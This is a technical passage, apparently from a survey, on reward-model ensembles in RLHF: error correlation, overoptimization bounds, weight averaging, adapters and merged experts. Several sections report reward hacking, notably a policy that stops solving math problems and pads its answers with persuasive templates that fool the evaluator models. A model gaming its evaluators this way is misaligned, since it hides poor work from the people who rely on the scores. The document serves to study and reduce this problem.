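| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Lowering the correlation between members' errors from 0.6 to 0.3 improves a five-member ensemble more than adding any number of similar members.

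Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a panel of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted a model's vote as an error if it differed from the majority human label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

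The judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, the vote would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets the best single judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%, though identifying the best judge requires labelled answers. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or by error rates estimated from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if errors were independent.

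The judges' agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked. They voted unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Choosing judges from different developers reduced the average error correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for two judges from the same developer to 0.39 for two from different developers. The three most similar pairs all combined judges from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most similar at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. People did better on the same measure, with ten human labels per item worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across the three datasets, assuming that the annotators were interchangeable.

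Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, a set of paired answers that is closer to a reward model's task, and found 1.99 effective votes. All four datasets ask for a choice between fixed options, so the correlation may differ when judges score open-ended text. On ambiguous items, the annotators' majority choice may be a poor standard of correctness. The experiment also used fixed items that had not been optimized against the judges. Training pushes a policy toward answers that the judges overrate, and the results don't show how this affects the correlation.

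### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

An ensemble would be safer if its members at least gave a warning when they were wrong together. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows why their scores cannot provide one. Split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a private part u_j, so that e_j = c + u_j. If these parts are independent of one another, then

Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

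expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the J scores around their mean. The shared part appears only in the first line. It raises or lowers all the scores together, so it cancels when one compares them. For five members with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the shared part has a variance of 0.6 and each private part 0.4. Averaging shrinks the private contribution to 0.08 and leaves the full 0.6. The expected disagreement is 0.32, all of it from the private parts. Disagreement thus measures the kind of error that averaging already reduces.

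No statistic computed from the members' scores alone can reveal an error they all share. The three reward models gave answer C scores of 4.0, 4.1 and 3.9. Its true quality could be 4, with errors of 0, 0.1 and −0.1, or it could be 1, with errors of 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9. Both cases produce the same scores. The paper proves the general result that adding any function of the answer to the true quality, and subtracting the same function from every member's error, leaves every score unchanged. To detect a shared error, a developer needs either a measure of quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

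This result is consistent with the failure of active learning that Gleave and Irving reported, although they attributed that failure to the similarity of the members. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also includes a small trial that used direct preference optimization to train a policy on the prompts where the judges disagreed most. In three runs, this improved a separate judge's score by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 compared with training on random prompts. Three runs are too few to establish a benefit or rule one out. Disagreement can still help identify ambiguous prompts and mistakes that a single member makes.

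If a developer estimates an ensemble's errors by comparing every member with one stronger judge, the judge's own errors look exactly like errors the members share, because they shift every member's apparent error by the same amount. In a simulation where the true variance of the average error was 0.625, a judge with a noise variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.626. Using two outside measures removes this distortion if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors. With two such measures, the simulated estimate was 0.623.

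Two such measures are hard to find in practice. In the paper's check, two reward models from different families gave moderately similar rankings of answers to mathematics problems, with a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so answers that one model ranked high tended to rank slightly lower with the other.

These difficulties affect the paper's estimate of how many independent members a real ensemble has. The paper combined four reward models from three families and measured their errors against a fifth model, from the Llama family. The four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent members, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.55 between their errors. If the Llama model is noisy, the true number is higher than 1.5. The comparison would also miss any errors the Llama model shared with the four, in which case the true number could be lower.

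### How search finds the shared error

The variance describes the error on a typical answer, but best-of-n tends to select answers with unusually large errors in their favour. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* bounds the error on the chosen answer. Let K be the number of candidate answers and v the variance of the ensemble's average error. The chosen answer's error cannot exceed the largest error among the K candidates, so bounding the largest error is enough.

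Assume that the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive t, the expected value of e^(t·error) is then at most e^(t²v/2) for each candidate, and the sum over all K is at most K·e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[largest error] ≤ (log K)/t + t·v/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2·log K / v), where it becomes

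E[score − true quality of the chosen answer] ≤ √(2v · log K)

The quality lost by not choosing the best candidate is at most twice as large on average.

The bound grows slowly with K, rising by a factor of 1.4 when K goes from 16 candidates to 256. Since v = σ²/J_eff, where J_eff is the effective number of members, an ensemble that searches K^(J_eff) candidates has the same bound as a single reward model that searches K. If 10 candidates are acceptable with a single model, then 10⁵, or 100,000, are acceptable with five independent members. With five members that have a correlation of 0.6, the number is 10^1.47, or about 30.

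Actual errors may stay well below the bound. In the paper's simulations with normal errors, the overstatement of the chosen answer never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12%. The bound assumes that the measured variance holds for the answers being searched, which is reasonable when all K answers come from a fixed policy. The proof does not cover a policy in training, which moves toward unfamiliar answers where the errors may be larger and more alike.

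Tests on real reward models are consistent with the general pattern. With 32 candidates from a very small language model (SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters), the score of the chosen answer overstated its quality by 1.19 standardized units for one reward model and by 0.80 for the average of four. Averaging improved the choice itself less, reducing the loss of quality relative to the best candidate from 1.80 to 1.62. Both comparisons are only descriptive, because the records did not allow a prompt-by-prompt analysis.

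A more careful test used five reward models and mathematics problems with known answers, of which the language model solved 3%. About 37% of the 120 test prompts had a correct answer among their 32 candidates, and the plain mean of the reward models' scores picked a correct answer for 10% of the prompts. No other combining rule clearly did better. Several reached 10.8%, or one more prompt, but with so few successes the test could hardly have detected a modest advantage. It did show a gain from ensembling itself, since five reward models chose a correct answer more often than single ones by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

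The paper also uses the theory to compute a certificate, meaning a guaranteed limit on the error for a particular set of reward models. The guarantee held but was uninformative, because every limit was as wide as the scoring scale permitted. The limits were this wide because the allowance for having only 80 pairs of answers was about 0.61, while the median estimate of the variance was 0.017. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take around 100,000 pairs.

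### Four evaluators and one persuasive template

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, on grade-school mathematics problems for a long time, using evaluators from several developers. They gave an evaluator each solution without the correct answer and asked it, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, even when the policy evaluated itself.

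With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had stopped solving the problems. It filled its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and repeated its final answer over and over.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards of four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The policy had found templates that most of the evaluators scored highly.

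Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities was already fairly cautious, because one low probability lowers the score sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the mean of the probabilities is about 75%, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 31%. The experiment does not show whether using the minimum would have delayed the collapse, since most but not all of the evaluators endorsed the templates. One evaluator was the policy itself, so the panel was also less independent than four separate models would have been. A KL penalty might have delayed the collapse, but the training objective did not include one.

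Outside information worked better than additional evaluators. In another experiment in which the policy evaluated itself, Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answers for 10% of the prompts, and accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training. With correct answers for only 1% of the prompts, accuracy declined slightly. The correct answers probably helped because the policy could not predict which of its solutions the evaluator would check against them, so an empty template sometimes received a very low reward. The method requires some questions with verifiable answers, which are common in mathematics but rare among requests for advice or essays.

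### What a growing ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a theorem that seems to contradict these failures. Let r* be the true reward and R_n the mean of n learned reward models. Let π(R_n) be the policy that solves the KL-penalized training objective exactly for R_n, and let π(r*) be the one that solves it for the true reward. As n grows,

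E[r* under π(R_n)] → E[r* under π(r*)]

and the expected gap shrinks at least in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many reward models. The limit is the quality that a developer would get by training on the true reward with the same KL penalty. It is lower than the highest quality possible, because the penalty still holds the policy back.

To prove this, Monteiro Paes and colleagues first show that the gap is at most a constant times the root-mean-square difference between R_n and r* on answers from the reference policy. The constant depends on the KL coefficient and on how much the true reward varies. The mean of n independent, unbiased estimates approaches the true value at the rate 1/√n, so the upper bound on the gap shrinks at the same rate.

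The theorem requires all rewards to stay within fixed limits and the n reward models to be independent draws from one distribution, such as all the possible training runs of one procedure. It also requires the average reward over that distribution to be correct for every prompt and answer. This last assumption rules out shared errors, which means c is zero in the notation above. Monteiro Paes and colleagues list the assumption among their limitations and leave systematic bias to future work.

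If the assumption fails and the training runs overrate an answer by b(x, y) on average, R_n converges to r* + b, and the policy converges to the best policy for that distorted reward. For example, if answer C has a true quality of 1 and reward models overrate it by 3 on average, its average score approaches 4 as the ensemble grows.

It also matters that the theorem requires an exact solution. In experiments on summarization and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO stayed far below it. A policy trained with PPO therefore may not behave like the one in the theorem.

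The size of the bias b depends on what varies between the training runs. When all members start from the same pretrained network, that network's peculiarities are part of b, and averaging does not remove them. Repeating the pretraining with new seeds turns some of them into errors that differ between members, which averaging can reduce. This would explain why varying the pretraining gave better ensembles than varying the fine-tuning. The annotators' slight preference for long summaries remains in b either way, because every member learns it from the same comparisons.

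## Cheaper ensembles and averaging the weights of reward models

An ensemble of k separate reward models needs k times the memory of one model and k times the computation to score each answer. Developers can reduce these requirements by letting the members share most of their parameters, or by merging them into a single network. But sharing parameters also makes the members more alike, and so more likely to make the same mistakes.

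### What separate reward models cost

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, timed reward models with 1.1 billion parameters. Training took about an hour for one model and about four hours for four. A single model scored a batch of 32 answers in 382 milliseconds, while an ensemble of four took 1,544 milliseconds, about four times as long. Storage also grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports 9.34 GB for one reward model built on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and roughly 90 GB for ten.

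Training the extra reward models is easier than scoring with them, because a developer can train the members one after another, but every member has to score every answer that the policy writes. PPO already keeps in memory the policy, the reference policy and usually a model that predicts future reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, could not run PPO with three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models because they would have had to load all three at once.

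### Several output layers on one network

In a reward model, the large network turns the prompt x and answer y into a list of numbers f(x, y). The output layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so the score is w · f(x, y). The list has 2,048 entries in Gemma-2B, so an output layer needs about 2,000 parameters. Ten output layers attached to one network add about 20,000 parameters and produce ten scores from a single pass through it.

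These scores can differ only in how they weight the same list. If nothing in f(x, y) separates a true answer from a false one, no output layer can tell them apart. The mean rule also gains little from this design, because

(w₁ · f + … + w_k · f) / k = w̄ · f

where w̄ is the average of the k sets of weights. The mean of the output layers is therefore equivalent to one output layer. Extra output layers change the reward only under a rule that compares the scores, such as the minimum or a variance penalty.

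*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* describes training one complete reward model, freezing its network and then training ten output layers on top. With the network frozen, the Bradley-Terry loss is a convex function of an output layer's weights, so it has no separate minima where training can end. Output layers trained to convergence on the same comparisons should therefore give nearly the same scores, whatever their starting values. To keep them different, the developer has to vary the data or stop training early.

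In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a shared network together with three output layers and took the minimum of the three scores. The policy and the reward model were OPT models with 1.3 billion parameters each, and a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model served as the gold model. After long PPO training, the shared design reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models and higher than those of a single one. It also needed much less training, with one pass through the preference data instead of three passes for each of the three separate models.

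The experiment covers one dataset and one family of models, and it doesn't measure how often the three output layers made the same mistake. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that using more than three output layers may add more noise than useful diversity. They also cite Gleave and Irving as evidence about output layers on a shared network, but that study fine-tuned the entire network separately for each ensemble member. Those members could differ more than output layers on a shared network can, and their disagreement still predicted errors poorly.

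### Small adapters on one network

A compromise is to let each member change the large network slightly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B·A

If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, the adapter contains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The ensemble members share W, but each has its own adapters and output layer.

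Let T be the number of parameters in the large network, L the number in an output layer and A the number in one member's adapters. The three designs have the following parameter counts.

| Design | Parameters in memory | Passes through the network per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | k(T + L) | k |
| One network with several output layers | T + kL | 1 |
| One network with adapters and output layers | T + kL + kA | k |

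Adapters save memory but little scoring time. They change the values inside the network, so each answer has to pass through it once per ensemble member.

Zhang and colleagues compared all three designs with three members each, using the mean score. GPT-4 judged the resulting answers against those of an older GPT-3 model. With best-of-n, the adapters did as well as separate reward models, and both beat several output layers. With PPO, where separate models would not fit in memory, the adapters did best. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, the policy trained with adapters scored 4.35 ± 0.12 and the one trained with several output layers 4.20 ± 0.10, so the difference is not much larger than the margins of error. (The paper also lists an MT-Bench score for separate reward models, although it reports that PPO could not run with them.)

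The adapters did not work well on a network that had never learned to predict rewards, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the whole network with several output layers on one preference dataset, and then trained the adapters on another. Every ensemble member therefore started with any mistakes the network had learned in the first stage.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that disagreement among five ordinary LoRA adapters was a poor warning of overoptimization. The disagreement increased quickly as the policy's KL divergence rose from 0 to 50, but it then failed to distinguish good answers from those of overoptimized policies, which had divergences of roughly 50 to 100.

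To push the members apart, they stacked the A matrices of all members and added a term to the training objective that favours a high value of

nuclear norm / Frobenius norm

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For five members of equal size, the ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm is √5, or about 2.2, times higher when their matrices point in unrelated directions than when they are identical. Random matrices with thousands of columns are nearly unrelated before training, so the term probably mainly keeps the members apart during training rather than separating them initially. It also acts on the parameters, and members with different parameters can still produce similar scores.

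With this term, disagreement rose more gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point. The term improved accuracy only slightly. On Llama2-7B, a single fully fine-tuned reward model predicted 68.5% of held-out preferences, ordinary adapters predicted 71.0%, and the more diverse adapters predicted 72.0%. On a network of about 330 million parameters, the two kinds of adapter were equally accurate. The diverse ensemble had only 1.25% as many trainable parameters as Llama2-7B has in total.

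Diversity alone did not prevent reward hacking in the summarization experiment, where a policy trained on the mean score of the diverse ensemble still clearly overoptimized. Subtracting a penalty based on the standard deviation of the scores stopped the gold score from declining. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can also discourage good answers that differ somewhat from the training data.

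Evidence from ordinary language models supports the worry about adapters. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately. The later the models separated, the less their predictions differed, and the decline followed a power law. Adapters separate only after pretraining ends, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that ensembles of adapters miss much of the diversity of independently trained models.

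### Averaging the parameters

Weight averaging goes further and leaves only one network to run. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, introduced it for reward models. The name stands for weight averaged reward models, and the method has three steps:

1. Start every reward model from the same pretrained language model, fine-tuned on demonstrations. Train an output layer while the rest of the network stays frozen, and give all the reward models a copy of it.
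2. Fine-tune the reward models separately on the same preference data, with small differences between the runs.
3. Average each parameter across the runs. With φ₁, …, φ_k for the parameters of the k reward models, the result is φ̄ = (φ₁ + … + φ_k) / k.

The averaged network is the same size and speed as a single reward model. Training still takes k runs, although developers often do several runs anyway to find good settings.

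Ramé and colleagues varied the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate, which is the share of a network's units that training switches off at random. They also started the runs from different checkpoints, copies of the language model saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps of fine-tuning on demonstrations. Averaging several checkpoints from a single reward-model run would have taken less compute, but it worked less well. Early checkpoints were less accurate, and late ones were too similar to each other.

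Averaging parameters approximates averaging scores when the networks are close together. Write φᵢ = φ̄ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the distance of run i from the average. For small distances, the score changes almost linearly:

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + g · δᵢ

Here g is the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter. The distances δᵢ add up to zero, so averaging the scores cancels the linear terms and gives approximately r(φ̄). The error grows with the square of the distances.

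### Why the networks need a common origin

There is no general reason to expect weight averaging to work for networks that are further apart. Reordering a network's units doesn't affect its output, so two networks may compute the same thing with their units in a different order.

Suppose a tiny reward model has two units. The first measures an answer's accuracy a, the second measures its politeness b, and the output layer gives them weights of 3 and 1, for a score of 3a + b. Another model has the same units in reverse order, with output weights of 1 and 3, so it gives the same score. If we average the two models' weights, both units measure (a + b)/2 and both output weights are 2. The score becomes 2a + 2b, which weights accuracy and politeness equally instead of three to one.

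Weight averaging therefore relies on linear mode connectivity. Two networks have this property if every network on the straight line between them is at least as accurate as the corresponding average of their accuracies. For any λ between 0 and 1,

Acc((1 − λ)·φ₁ + λ·φ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)·Acc(φ₁) + λ·Acc(φ₂)

Under the definition, if two reward models are 70% and 74% accurate, the network halfway between them must be at least 72% accurate, but it doesn't have to beat the better of the two.

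Pretraining makes this possible by settling what each unit does before the runs separate. Fine-tuning then makes comparatively small changes, so the networks stay in the same region of low loss. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained from scratch lacked the property even when they started from the same random values. They also kept the learning rates within a modest range, because runs that move too far apart can lose the property.

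In their tests, pairs of fine-tuned reward models had the property on summaries from policies other than those that produced the training data. The gains over single models were small, with all accuracies between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Averaging parameters and averaging scores gave almost the same accuracy, as the linear approximation predicts.

Weight averaging only works for reward models that share the same pretraining, which rules out the most effective source of diversity found so far. Eisenstein and colleagues obtained better ensembles by pretraining each member separately. Developers also can't average the weights of reward models with different architectures, though they can easily combine their scores.

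### Features that only some runs learn

Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging weights can be better than averaging scores when some labels are wrong. Their argument uses a simplified reward model with two layers. The first detects features of an answer, and the second turns them into a score. If a training run learns a feature, the first layer detects it with strength 1 and the second gives it a weight of 1. If it misses the feature, both numbers are 0.

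Let p be the share of runs that learn a given feature. In those runs, the feature has a strength of 1 in the first layer and a weight of 1 in the second, so it adds 1 × 1 = 1 to the score. In the others it adds 0, so averaging the scores gives it a weight of p. Averaging the parameters instead averages each layer separately, which gives the feature a strength of p in the first layer and a weight of p in the second. Its weight in the averaged network is therefore p × p = p². If two runs in ten learn a feature, it has a weight of 0.2 in the averaged scores and 0.04 in the averaged network.

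Compare a feature that 90% of runs learn with one that 20% learn:

- averaging scores: 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5
- averaging parameters: 0.9² / 0.2² = 0.81 / 0.04 ≈ 20

Weight averaging thus favours the common feature much more strongly. Wrong labels follow no general pattern, so a network must memorize them through incidental details, and different runs may use different details. These details are features with a low p, so they mostly disappear. The effect would be stronger in a network with more layers, with a weight of p³ for three layers.

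By the same calculation, averaging the weights does not remove errors that every run learns. If every run learns to reward long answers, that feature has p = 1, and p² is also 1. Its influence even grows relative to that of a useful feature that 90% of runs learn, from 1.11 times as large to 1.23 times. Ramé and colleagues give the same example as a limitation, noting that if each reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, the averaged one probably will too.

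A useful feature can also have a low p. If only one run in five learns to notice subtle factual errors, weight averaging suppresses that skill along with memorized noise. The argument works best when the important features are easy to learn and the mistakes are haphazard.

The derivation assumes that features don't interact, that each run learns a feature completely or not at all, and that the number of runs is very large. In practice, reward models fine-tuned from one network probably differ in how fully they learn each feature. The two methods differ by p − p² because both layers tend to learn a feature in the same runs, and averaging each layer separately discards that correlation. The linear approximation leaves out second-order effects like this one, so the difference should be small when the runs' weights stay close together.

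To test the idea, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and compared averaging two reward models' weights with averaging their scores. The weight-averaged network matched the swapped labels less often, which indicates less memorization. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs, similar or better on held-out pairs, and better on summaries from other policies. The advantage on those summaries was small, and both methods were about 71% accurate for the pair of models shown in the main results.

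### How well WARM trains a policy

Ramé and colleagues ran their main experiments on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained ten reward models using PaLM-XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM language model. The larger PaLM-L supplied the preference labels in place of people. They ranked the reward models by accuracy on summaries from other policies, then averaged the weights of the best two, the best six, or all ten.

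A control reward model, which was larger than the others and pretrained separately, scored the quality of the resulting summaries, and PaLM-L compared the summaries in pairs.

In best-of-n selection from up to 1,000 candidates, summaries chosen by the average of six reward models won up to 92.5% of comparisons against randomly chosen ones. No other selection method won more than half of its comparisons against the six-model average. The control model also rated the averaged networks above single reward models and above the averaged scores of two, whether the labels were correct or partly swapped.

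Reinforcement learning gave larger differences. Ramé and colleagues trained the policy with a KL penalty and a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. With correct labels, the policy trained on the six-model average for 3,500 steps won 79.4% of comparisons against the policy trained on the best single reward model for 3,000 steps. When they swapped 25% of the labels, the averaged networks again led to higher control scores than the single models.

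Averaging all ten reward models delayed the collapse in quality but did not raise its peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect the peak did not rise because the last four models were less accurate.

To save computation, Ramé and colleagues tested averaged scores with only two reward models. In reinforcement learning, this led to early reward hacking and a much lower control score than averaging the weights of two models. Weight averaging therefore did better with two models, but the experiment doesn't show whether averaging the scores of six separate reward models would have matched the six-model weight average.

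The gap at two members is surprising because the two methods were almost equally accurate. Ramé and colleagues argue that an averaged network's score changes less abruptly when the text changes slightly, which makes it easier for a policy to learn from. This explanation fits the results, but accuracy tests cannot confirm it.

As in the experiments with gold models, one model, PaLM-L, both provided the training labels and judged the final summaries, so summaries that matched its biases would be rated as better. The control model offers a partial check. No people judged the summaries, so the 79.4% is a rate of agreement with PaLM-L.

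An averaged network also gives only one score, so the developer can no longer take the minimum of several scores or penalize their variance. This matters only where those rules work better than the plain mean.

### Training experts and merging them

Weight averaging still requires several training runs. Fu and Xue's UMM-RM ("upcycle-and-merge" reward model) instead trains a single network that contains all the parts to be averaged. It uses a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects which ones process each piece of text.

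Fu and Xue start from an ordinary language model and copy its feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token (a word or part of a word) separately. Each converted layer gets eight identical copies. One is a shared expert that processes every token, with a fixed weight α of 0.75. The router chooses two, four or six of the other seven, which share the remaining weight of 0.25.

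Training on preference data makes the experts differ. Fu and Xue then merge them into one block by averaging their parameters:

θ = α·θ₀ + g₁·θ₁ + … + g₇·θ₇, with g₁ + … + g₇ = 1 − α

Here θ₀ is the shared expert's parameters, and g₁ to g₇ are the weights on the other experts. These weights start equal, at about 0.036 each, and a short further round of training on 1,000 preference pairs adjusts them. The merged reward model is the same size as the original network. The experts' common starting point should help the averaging work, as it does in WARM.

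Training with TinyLlama, the 1.1-billion-parameter model used for the figures above, took about two hours, half as long as training an ensemble of four. The merged model scored answers as fast as the ordinary one, while the unmerged mixture of experts took 2.39 times as long.

With six active experts during training, the merged reward model led to better policies than the alternatives. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared the policies' answers.

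| Opponent of UMM-RM with six experts | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 36.4 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
| Single reward model | 36.4 | 42.3 | 21.3 |
| Ensemble of four, mean | 22.0 | 60.4 | 17.6 |
| Ensemble of four, minimum | 28.3 | 60.2 | 11.5 |
| Ensemble of four, variance penalty | 23.9 | 62.4 | 13.7 |

UMM-RM's lead over the mean ensemble is only 4.4 percentage points, and with four active experts it lost, with 11.8% wins and 17.1% losses. The number of active experts may matter because merging changes their weights. With two active experts, each gets an average weight of 0.125 during training but only about 0.036 after merging. With six, the weight during training is about 0.042, so merging changes the network's calculation less.

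Fu and Xue also compared UMM-RM with WARM, for which they averaged the weights of three reward models trained with different learning rates. UMM-RM with four or six experts generally reached higher gold scores than WARM during PPO. The gold model was a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some errors with all the methods. The WARM baseline also averaged only three models, whereas Ramé and colleagues got their best results with six.

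The ordinary reward models were weak baselines. The one built on TinyLlama picked the preferred answer in only 44.6% of a set of helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing. The mean ensemble reached 55.0%, and UMM-RM with six experts reached 57.6%. Another ordinary reward model, built on a 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, was right on 38.6% of harmlessness comparisons. Improvements over such models may not carry over to stronger ones, and Fu and Xue acknowledge that they tested only small and medium-sized networks.

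UMM-RM reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Its gold score peaked and then declined, but stayed well above the single reward model's. When Fu and Xue lowered the shared expert's weight to 0.1, the reward kept rising late in training while the gold score fell. A weight of 0.75 gave the highest peak, but 0.5 gave the best final result. With six active experts, merging was mainly useful for speed. The unmerged network's gold score generally kept increasing throughout training, while the merged network's score peaked and then declined.

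### One larger reward model

A developer with the resources for five reward models could instead use one about five times as large. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are less prone to overoptimization, so a fair test would compare an ensemble with a single larger model that uses the same resources. None of the reward model experiments described here makes this comparison.

Coste and colleagues come closest, because they tested reward models of several sizes, but they compared each ensemble only with single models of the same size as its members. Five of their smallest models have 35 million parameters in total, so comparing them with the single model of 44 million would have been nearly fair. They defend ensembles on the practical grounds that a larger reward model requires a larger pretrained language model, while an ensemble only requires repeating the fine-tuning, which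 takes much less compute than pretraining. This argument is weaker when a larger pretrained model is already available, as it often is in open model families.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies models that predict text, trained on a fixed amount of data with unlimited computation. Making a single model larger lowered its loss towards an estimated limit of 3.43, while adding more models of 300 million parameters to an ensemble lowered the loss towards an estimated limit of 3.34. A possible explanation is that a single model tends to learn one of several useful features, and independently trained models learn different ones. The comparison is relevant to reward models because their training data is also limited. But if useful features do differ between runs in this way, each has a low probability p of being learned in a given run, and averaging the parameters would suppress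 the features that make the ensemble better.

With a limited budget, the answer depends on how much the members disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the part of a model's avoidable loss that an ensemble can remove its visible part. The remainder comes from errors that all members share. In their measurements, avoidable loss fell with the number of parameters N roughly as N^(−η), with η between 0.19 and 0.31 for publicly available models. Suppose η is 0.25 and a developer replaces one model with two of half the size. Each has 2^0.25, or 1.19, times the avoidable loss of the large one. Averaging two members recovers half of the visible part, so the pair does better only if

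1.19 · (1 − v/2) < 1

where v is the visible share of the avoidable loss. This requires v to be above about 32%.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the visible share increases with model size, because shared errors shrink faster than disagreement. As models grow, ensembles therefore become more competitive with a single larger model that has the same total number of parameters. Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained network start to differ only very late in training, which lowers their disagreement and makes the 32% harder to reach.

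## Combining reward models that measure different things

Reward models that measure different properties can score the same response differently without any of them being wrong. A refusal to explain how a poison works may deserve a high score for harmlessness and a low one for helpfulness. The developer has to decide how much of one property to give up for the other.

### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

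The most common method is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + … + w_k · r_k(x, y)

The weights are positive and usually add up to one, and R replaces the single reward in the training objective. With weights of 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.25 for harmlessness, a change to an answer raises R if it lowers the harmlessness score by less than three points for each point of helpfulness it adds. The free constants in Bradley-Terry scores cause no problems here, as with the plain mean.

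A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another. Among policies that stay equally close to the reference policy, the one with the highest weighted sum of rewards is always on the front, because any policy that was better on one reward and no worse on the rest would have a higher sum. Training with different weights gives different points on the front, but each point requires its own training run.

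A weighted sum can miss good compromises between individual answers. Suppose three answers score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for helpfulness and harmlessness. No answer beats the balanced one on both properties, yet best-of-n never picks it, because its weighted sum is 4 for any weights that add up to 1, while one of the other two always reaches at least 5. A policy that gives each of the other two answers half the time averages 5 on both rewards, so it scores higher than a policy that always gives the balanced answer, even though its users get either dangerous instructions or a refusal.

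The result of combining rewards also depends on how many of them are alike. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) warns that a combined reward can produce uneven results, particularly when a few objectives conflict with a larger group of similar ones. If three of four equally weighted rewards measure aspects of style and the fourth measures accuracy, style gets three quarters of the total weight.

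### Why the wider spread wins

Optimization responds to differences in score between answers, so a reward's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt have helpfulness scores with a standard deviation of 4 and harmlessness scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are independent. With equal weights, helpfulness accounts for 98% of the variance in the sum. Tripling the weight on harmlessness raises its share to only 12%. The two rewards have equal influence when the weight on harmlessness is eight times the weight on helpfulness.

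In Bradley-Terry training, the spread of a reward model's scores partly reflects how much annotators agree. If 99% of them prefer one answer over another, the fitted difference in reward is 4.6, compared with 0.4 if 60% do. A property that people judge easily, such as whether an answer is in the right language, can therefore outweigh a subtle one such as accuracy in the combined reward, even if the developer considers accuracy more important.

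Dividing each reward by its standard deviation over the reference policy's answers removes the initial imbalance, but these standard deviations change during training. Once nearly every answer is harmless, the harmlessness reward hardly varies, and its influence shrinks until the policy starts to write harmful answers again.

### Llama 2's switch between two reward models

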